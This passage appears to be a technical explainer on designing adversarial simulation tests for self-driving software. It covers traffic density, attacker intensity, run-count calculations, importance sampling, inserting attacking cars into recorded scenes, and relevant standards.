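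Weather can stay fixed, which halves the number of runs but limits the results to that weather. It must not change together with traffic, as it did in the ACERO experiment. Testing the two combinations of traffic and weather that Song and colleagues left out would take another 7,000 runs. At ACERO's average speed, those runs would take about 37 days on one computer, or 12 on the three they used.

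Testing every combination of weather and traffic also shows whether traffic has a larger effect in the rain, but detecting such a difference takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The design above has 40 combinations. If the tester uses the same 100 starting conditions in each, every driving task needs 4,000 runs, or about 12 days for openpilot and 25 for Autoware on one computer. Each density then gets 1,000 runs, although these carry less information than 1,000 runs with different starting conditions. Repeating the design on several roads would show whether the results hold beyond one map.

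Each combination also needs runs in which the attacker's car drives normally, to show how many crashes would happen without an attack. These runs take less compute because they don't involve searching for an attack.

### How hard the attacker tries

Traffic may hinder a cautious attacker more than a reckless one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, describe a way to vary this. Their hostile car learns by trial and reward, and a setting called α determines what it earns rewards for:

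reward = sin(α) × disruption of the victim + cos(α) × the attacker's own progress + terms for bad driving and collisions

When α is 0, the car's only objective is its own progress, apart from the last two terms. As α rises to its maximum of π/2 (90 degrees), disruption replaces progress as the objective. A tester could run each traffic density at a low, medium and high α to see whether traffic blocks only the milder attackers.

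As designed, this attacker can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It never tries to change lanes, so a car in the next lane cannot block a lane change. Testing how traffic blocks attackers requires an attacker that can also steer.

### Different additions expose different faults

The DriveFuzz results support testing several kinds of disturbance. DriveFuzz can change a scene using four strategies, and Kim and colleagues list which strategies exposed each of 30 new faults in Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA.

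| Strategy | What it adds to the scene | Faults listed under this strategy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Road users that obey the rules | 1 |
| Adversarial maneuvers | Nearby road users that, for example, cut in | 3 |
| Entropy | Road users that stand still or move in a straight line regardless of traffic | 4 |
| Instability | Slippery patches | 2 |

The other 20 faults appear under all four strategies. If the list is complete, a tester who added only law-abiding traffic would have missed nine faults, and one who used only adversarial maneuvers would have missed seven.

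The strategies may differ less than they appear to from these numbers. Neither driving system tried to avoid collisions from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues list these faults under entropy for Autoware and under adversarial maneuvers for Behavior Agent, although another road user approaching in a similar way could presumably expose them in either system. A longer search might have found more of the faults under several strategies.

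DriveFuzz also cannot show how the failure rate changes with traffic. It adds one road user or slippery patch at a time, keeps the version of the scene in which the victim drives worst, and stops at the first failure. A scene therefore reaches many road users only if the victim did not fail with fewer. DriveFuzz is better for finding faults, which researchers can then examine with a crossed design.

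### What to record

Violation and collision counts do not explain why traffic helps or hinders an attack. A more useful record would include:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Violations, including those without a collision | Does the attack still disturb the victim? |
| Each collision, in order, with the impact speed | Who gets hit, and how hard? |
| Whether the victim could have avoided the crash | Did the software fail, or was there no way out? |
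| Attacker moves that the program rejected, and which road user was in the way | Does traffic block the attacker? |
| Density and average speed around the victim during the attack | Did the scene have the intended traffic? |

To record rejected moves, ACERO would only need to save which constraint each discarded command broke and which road user was involved. The road user matters because only moves rejected because of someone other than the victim, such as a cyclist, reveal anything about traffic. The tester should report these rejections as a share of all moves tried, since a longer search tries more moves.

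To find out whether a crash was avoidable, the tester can return to a moment a few seconds earlier and control the victim vehicle directly, trying many combinations of braking and steering. The crash was avoidable if at least one combination avoids everyone nearby. Unlike the two-vehicle score in ScenePilot, this check accounts for bystanders, but it does not determine who was responsible.

The tester can then remove the third parties and repeat the test. If the victim can escape only when the cyclist is absent, the cyclist was blocking its last escape route. Counting such cases at each traffic density would provide the missing evidence on how often traffic traps the victim.

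To return a test to an earlier moment while the driving software remained in control, Song and colleagues restarted the scene and repeated all the earlier commands. They found that restoring only the previous moment could leave the software with inconsistent sensor data in its memory.

### Results for each driving task

Adding up the results of different driving tasks can hide opposite effects, as it did in the ACERO experiment. The total also depends on how many runs each task gets. Song and colleagues found 179 violations in the sparse scenes and 162 in the fuller ones. If they had run the FollowCar task twice as often and found violations at the same rates, the totals would have been 219 and 240, and traffic would have seemed to help the attacker.

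A combined figure is meaningful only if the tester weights each task by how often it matters in practice. For attacks, nobody knows those weights, because an attacker can choose the task on which the victim performs worst. Testers should therefore report the results for individual tasks first.

### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. If the failure rates in two conditions are a and b, a standard approximation is:

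runs per condition = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. By this formula, detecting ACERO's overall fall from 5.11% to 4.63% would take about 31,000 runs per condition, nearly nine times as many as the researchers ran.

An attack search took an average of 251 seconds for openpilot and 542 for Autoware. Weighted by task count (two for openpilot, five for Autoware), the average is 459 seconds, so 31,000 runs would take about 164 days on one computer, and running both conditions would take about 328. Setting up the scene takes about 326 of Autoware's 542 seconds, so faster setup would save more time than a faster search.

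The same calculation gives very different numbers for individual tasks:

| Task | Failure rate, sparse scenes | Failure rate, fuller scenes | Runs per condition | Days for both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | 12.6% | 7.6% | 570 | 3 |
| FollowCar | 8.0% | 15.6% | 280 | 2 |
| ReactSO | 1.6% | 1.2% | 13,500 | 170 |
| ReactLC | 8.4% | 3.0% | 290 | 4 |
| ReactEV | 1.8% | 2.6% | 5,300 | 66 |
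| ReactMO | 3.4% | 2.4% | 4,400 | 55 |

A few hundred runs are enough to detect changes as large as those in FollowCar and ReactLC. Testing six tasks at once requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number of runs needed by about half. Planning for smaller effects than those observed is also wise, because the largest differences in an experiment are often partly due to luck.

Small changes in how often rare failures occur take much more testing to detect. A tester with limited time could focus on tasks where the attack often succeeds, but would then learn little about ReactMO, the task that most directly concerns pedestrians and cyclists.

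### Running the same attack twice

Pairing runs can reduce the number of runs a test needs. The tester runs each starting condition once without extra traffic and once with it, then compares the results. Apart from the added traffic, both runs start with the same cars, positions and speeds, which removes much of the chance variation from the comparison.

Suppose that 511 of 10,000 starting conditions lead to a successful attack in sparse scenes and 463 do in traffic. If 400 starting conditions lead to success in both, traffic has prevented 111 attacks and made 63 new ones possible. Only these 174 cases show the effect of traffic. If the results in the two settings agree this often, about 5,900 pairs would be enough, which would take 63 days instead of 328.

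The saving depends on the two runs differing only in traffic. ACERO picks random points within the attacker's reach, so two searches from the same start can differ by chance. Using the same random choices in both runs would help, but the simulator may still behave differently, since Kim and colleagues found that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results for the same scene. Repeating some runs unchanged would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

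Replaying the commands of attacks that have already succeeded takes even less time. Song and colleagues needed an average of 164 seconds per replay for openpilot and 326 for Autoware. At those speeds, replaying all 341 successful attacks in the other set of scenes would take about 21 hours on one computer. To find out which attacks depended on a particular road user, testers could replay the 162 attacks from the fuller scenes four times, leaving out a different one of the four added road users each time. This would take about 38 hours.

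However, a replayed attacker cannot adapt. If a cyclist blocks the original path, the replay fails even though the attacker might have found another. Replays therefore show only whether traffic stops a particular maneuver. To test whether the attacker could still succeed some other way, researchers need to run a new search with the new traffic present.

### Importance sampling

Another way to save runs is to make dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Each run receives a weight:

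weight = p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here x is what happened in the run, p(x) is its probability in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If an event is 100 times as likely in the test as in normal traffic, each time it happens in the test counts as one hundredth of an occurrence.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies this to highway driving. At each moment, the program multiplies the natural probability of each maneuver a nearby vehicle could make by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. It then selects the vehicle whose maneuvers have the highest total and makes its dangerous maneuvers more likely. The other vehicles drive normally.

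A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in during 0.2% of encounters, and the victim crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.02%. In the test, the program uses natural driving half the time and forces a cut-in the other half, so the neighbour cuts in during 50.1% of runs. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.501, or about 0.004.

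1,000 test runs would produce about 501 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Multiplying 50 by 0.004 gives 0.2 crashes per 1,000 runs, which is the correct rate of 0.02%. Ordinary testing would need about 250,000 runs to produce 50 crashes.

When the program changes the probabilities of several moves in one run, it multiplies their weights. Two such cut-ins would give a combined weight of about 0.000016. Moves with unchanged probabilities have a weight of 1.

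Feng and colleagues' program altered only 1.5% to 1.7% of nearby vehicles' maneuvers. It reduced the number of tests needed from 44 million to 87,400 for one simulated car and from 141 million to 23,200 for another. The weighted rates of five crash types matched those in normal simulated traffic within the precision of the test.

A later study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), trained a neural network to set the probability of the dangerous maneuvers. The network learned only from moments that could lead to a crash, which made up less than 1% of the steps. The crash rate rose from 0.0000158% of tests in normal traffic to 0.321% in the altered traffic. Each crash in the altered traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 0.00005 of a crash. Without this weighting, the test would have overestimated the crash rate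 by a factor of about 20,000.

The number of tests fell from 190 million to 91,000. The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a method that further tailors the altered traffic to the vehicle being tested. It can start from several stand-in models of how a vehicle might behave. In theory, the most efficient test chooses each maneuver in proportion to its natural probability multiplied by the chance that the tested vehicle would then crash. In the cut-in example, the neighbour would cut in every time under this test.

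Testing only cut-ins would be risky if the stand-in model were wrong, because the tests would miss any crashes that happen when the neighbouring vehicle stays in its lane. Feng and colleagues' 2021 program avoids this problem by mixing in some natural driving.

### Importance sampling for attacks

ACERO would gain much less from this method because its attacks already succeed in about 5% of runs, whereas the crashes in those highway studies were extremely rare. The studies also aimed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% of its true value, which is far too imprecise to detect a 9.5% fall. Reducing the margin to 5% would take about 36 times as many tests.

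Importance sampling also requires the natural probability of whatever the tester changes. Nobody knows this probability for attacks, so the method cannot estimate how often they would cause crashes on real roads. But a tester can measure how other vehicles are normally arranged. The tester could therefore assume that an attack takes place, make unfavourable arrangements of those vehicles more common, and weight the results to correct for this.

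This would help show how often a lone attacker would encounter the kind of traffic that SCENGE arranges on purpose. The test would also have to include enough arrangements that block the attacker to reliably estimate how often traffic protects the victim.

Existing data cover only part of what such a test needs. Feng and colleagues based their 2021 study on highway driving at 72 to 144 km/h, in daylight and on dry roads. A tester would need separate probabilities for slow, dense traffic and for junctions with pedestrians and cyclists.

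### Replayed and reacting traffic

Background vehicles that replay recorded journeys follow realistic paths and move identically in every run, which suits paired tests. But they cannot react, so they may hit a victim that stops unexpectedly or block an attacker that real drivers would have let in.

Replays also make it hard to vary traffic density. If the tester deletes half the vehicles from a recording, the rest still brake and change lanes for cars that are no longer there. Recorded vehicles also don't react to any that the tester adds.

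Reacting vehicles avoid these problems but may drive unrealistically. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres with each of three versions of common driving models. They found that the distributions of speeds and gaps looked unnatural because the models had too little random variation. However, the models were tuned to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai, and the researchers did not have the original data from either place, which weakens the comparison.

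One way to vary traffic is to choose each vehicle's next move at random, weighted by how often drivers in Michigan made that move in a similar situation. This produced speeds and gaps close to the recorded ones, but each vehicle made one decision per second and completed any lane change within that second. That may be too coarse for an attack that depends on tenths of a second.

As a practical compromise, testers can use reacting traffic for the main comparison and repeat one density with replayed traffic. If the attack succeeds equally often in both, the type of traffic probably matters little. If replayed traffic produces many more collisions from behind, testers should not treat those collisions as evidence about real drivers. DriveFuzz also allows a mixture of behaviors, because each added road user can obey traffic rules, follow a fixed series of maneuvers, move in a straight line or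 stand still.

### Adding an attacker to recorded traffic

Recorded scenes often contain no car in a suitable position to attack. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, get around this by inserting a new one. (This Kim did not work on DriveFuzz.) Their program, COSTER, starts with the collision and works backwards:

1. It looks for the moment when the likely speeds of vehicles around the victim vary most.
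2. It places a new car against the victim, in a position and with a speed that would be plausible on that part of the road.
3. It reconstructs a path that could have brought the car there, checking the surrounding vehicles at each step.

Inserting an attacking car into recorded scenes makes many more of them usable than altering the path of a car already there, but where the program puts the attacker affects realism. COSTER, which inserts a car, could turn 74.1% of scenes into collisions, while CAT and SEAL, which alter an existing car's path, could do so for 8.9% and 8.7%. Adv-BMT also inserts a car and reached 61.2%, but 62.3% of its attackers crossed the edge of the road, compared with 10.2% for COSTER.

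The low figures for CAT and SEAL point to another problem for density experiments. A program that needs a car already near the victim will probably reject more scenes from quiet roads than from busy ones. The quiet scenes that remain may be unusually crowded around the victim. Inserting an attacker reduces this bias and lets the tester use the same kind of attack at every density.

COSTER could introduce a different bias when it chooses the collision time, because it favours moments when traffic is moving at varied speeds. Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may miss dangerous scenes with more uniform speeds. A tester comparing densities could choose the moment at random instead, but in Kim and Choi's tests this made the collisions less varied, reducing the spread of impact speeds from 4.75 to 4.12 metres per second.

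COSTER's attackers hit the victim in 100% of the scenes it produces because the program first places the two cars in contact and then computes how they got there, with the victim following its recorded path. This figure is therefore not a success rate, and the tester has to rerun the scene with a victim that can react to measure whether the attack works. A control run should include the same extra car driving harmlessly, because inserting the attacker also adds a vehicle to the traffic.

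The program handles only collisions between vehicles, so it cannot replace the runs with pedestrians and cyclists in the crossed design.

### Standards and regulations

In 2021, Feng and colleagues wrote that there was no agreed procedure for testing automated vehicles, and that existing rules such as ISO 26262 covered the safety of components and systems but not how well a car drives itself. More specific documents have since appeared. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with test scenarios, and ISO 34503 covers how to specify the conditions in which an automated system should operate. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles.

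Complying with a standard does not in itself show that a vehicle can withstand attacks in traffic. A standard may require developers to state the traffic conditions for which a car is suitable without requiring tests at several traffic densities. It may also require a test with a careless driver who cuts in once, but not one with an attacker who looks for the moment when the software is weakest. Before relying on compliance as a defence against attacks, developers should check whether the current texts, including the UN rules on automated driving systems and US guidance, cover density and deliberate attacks.
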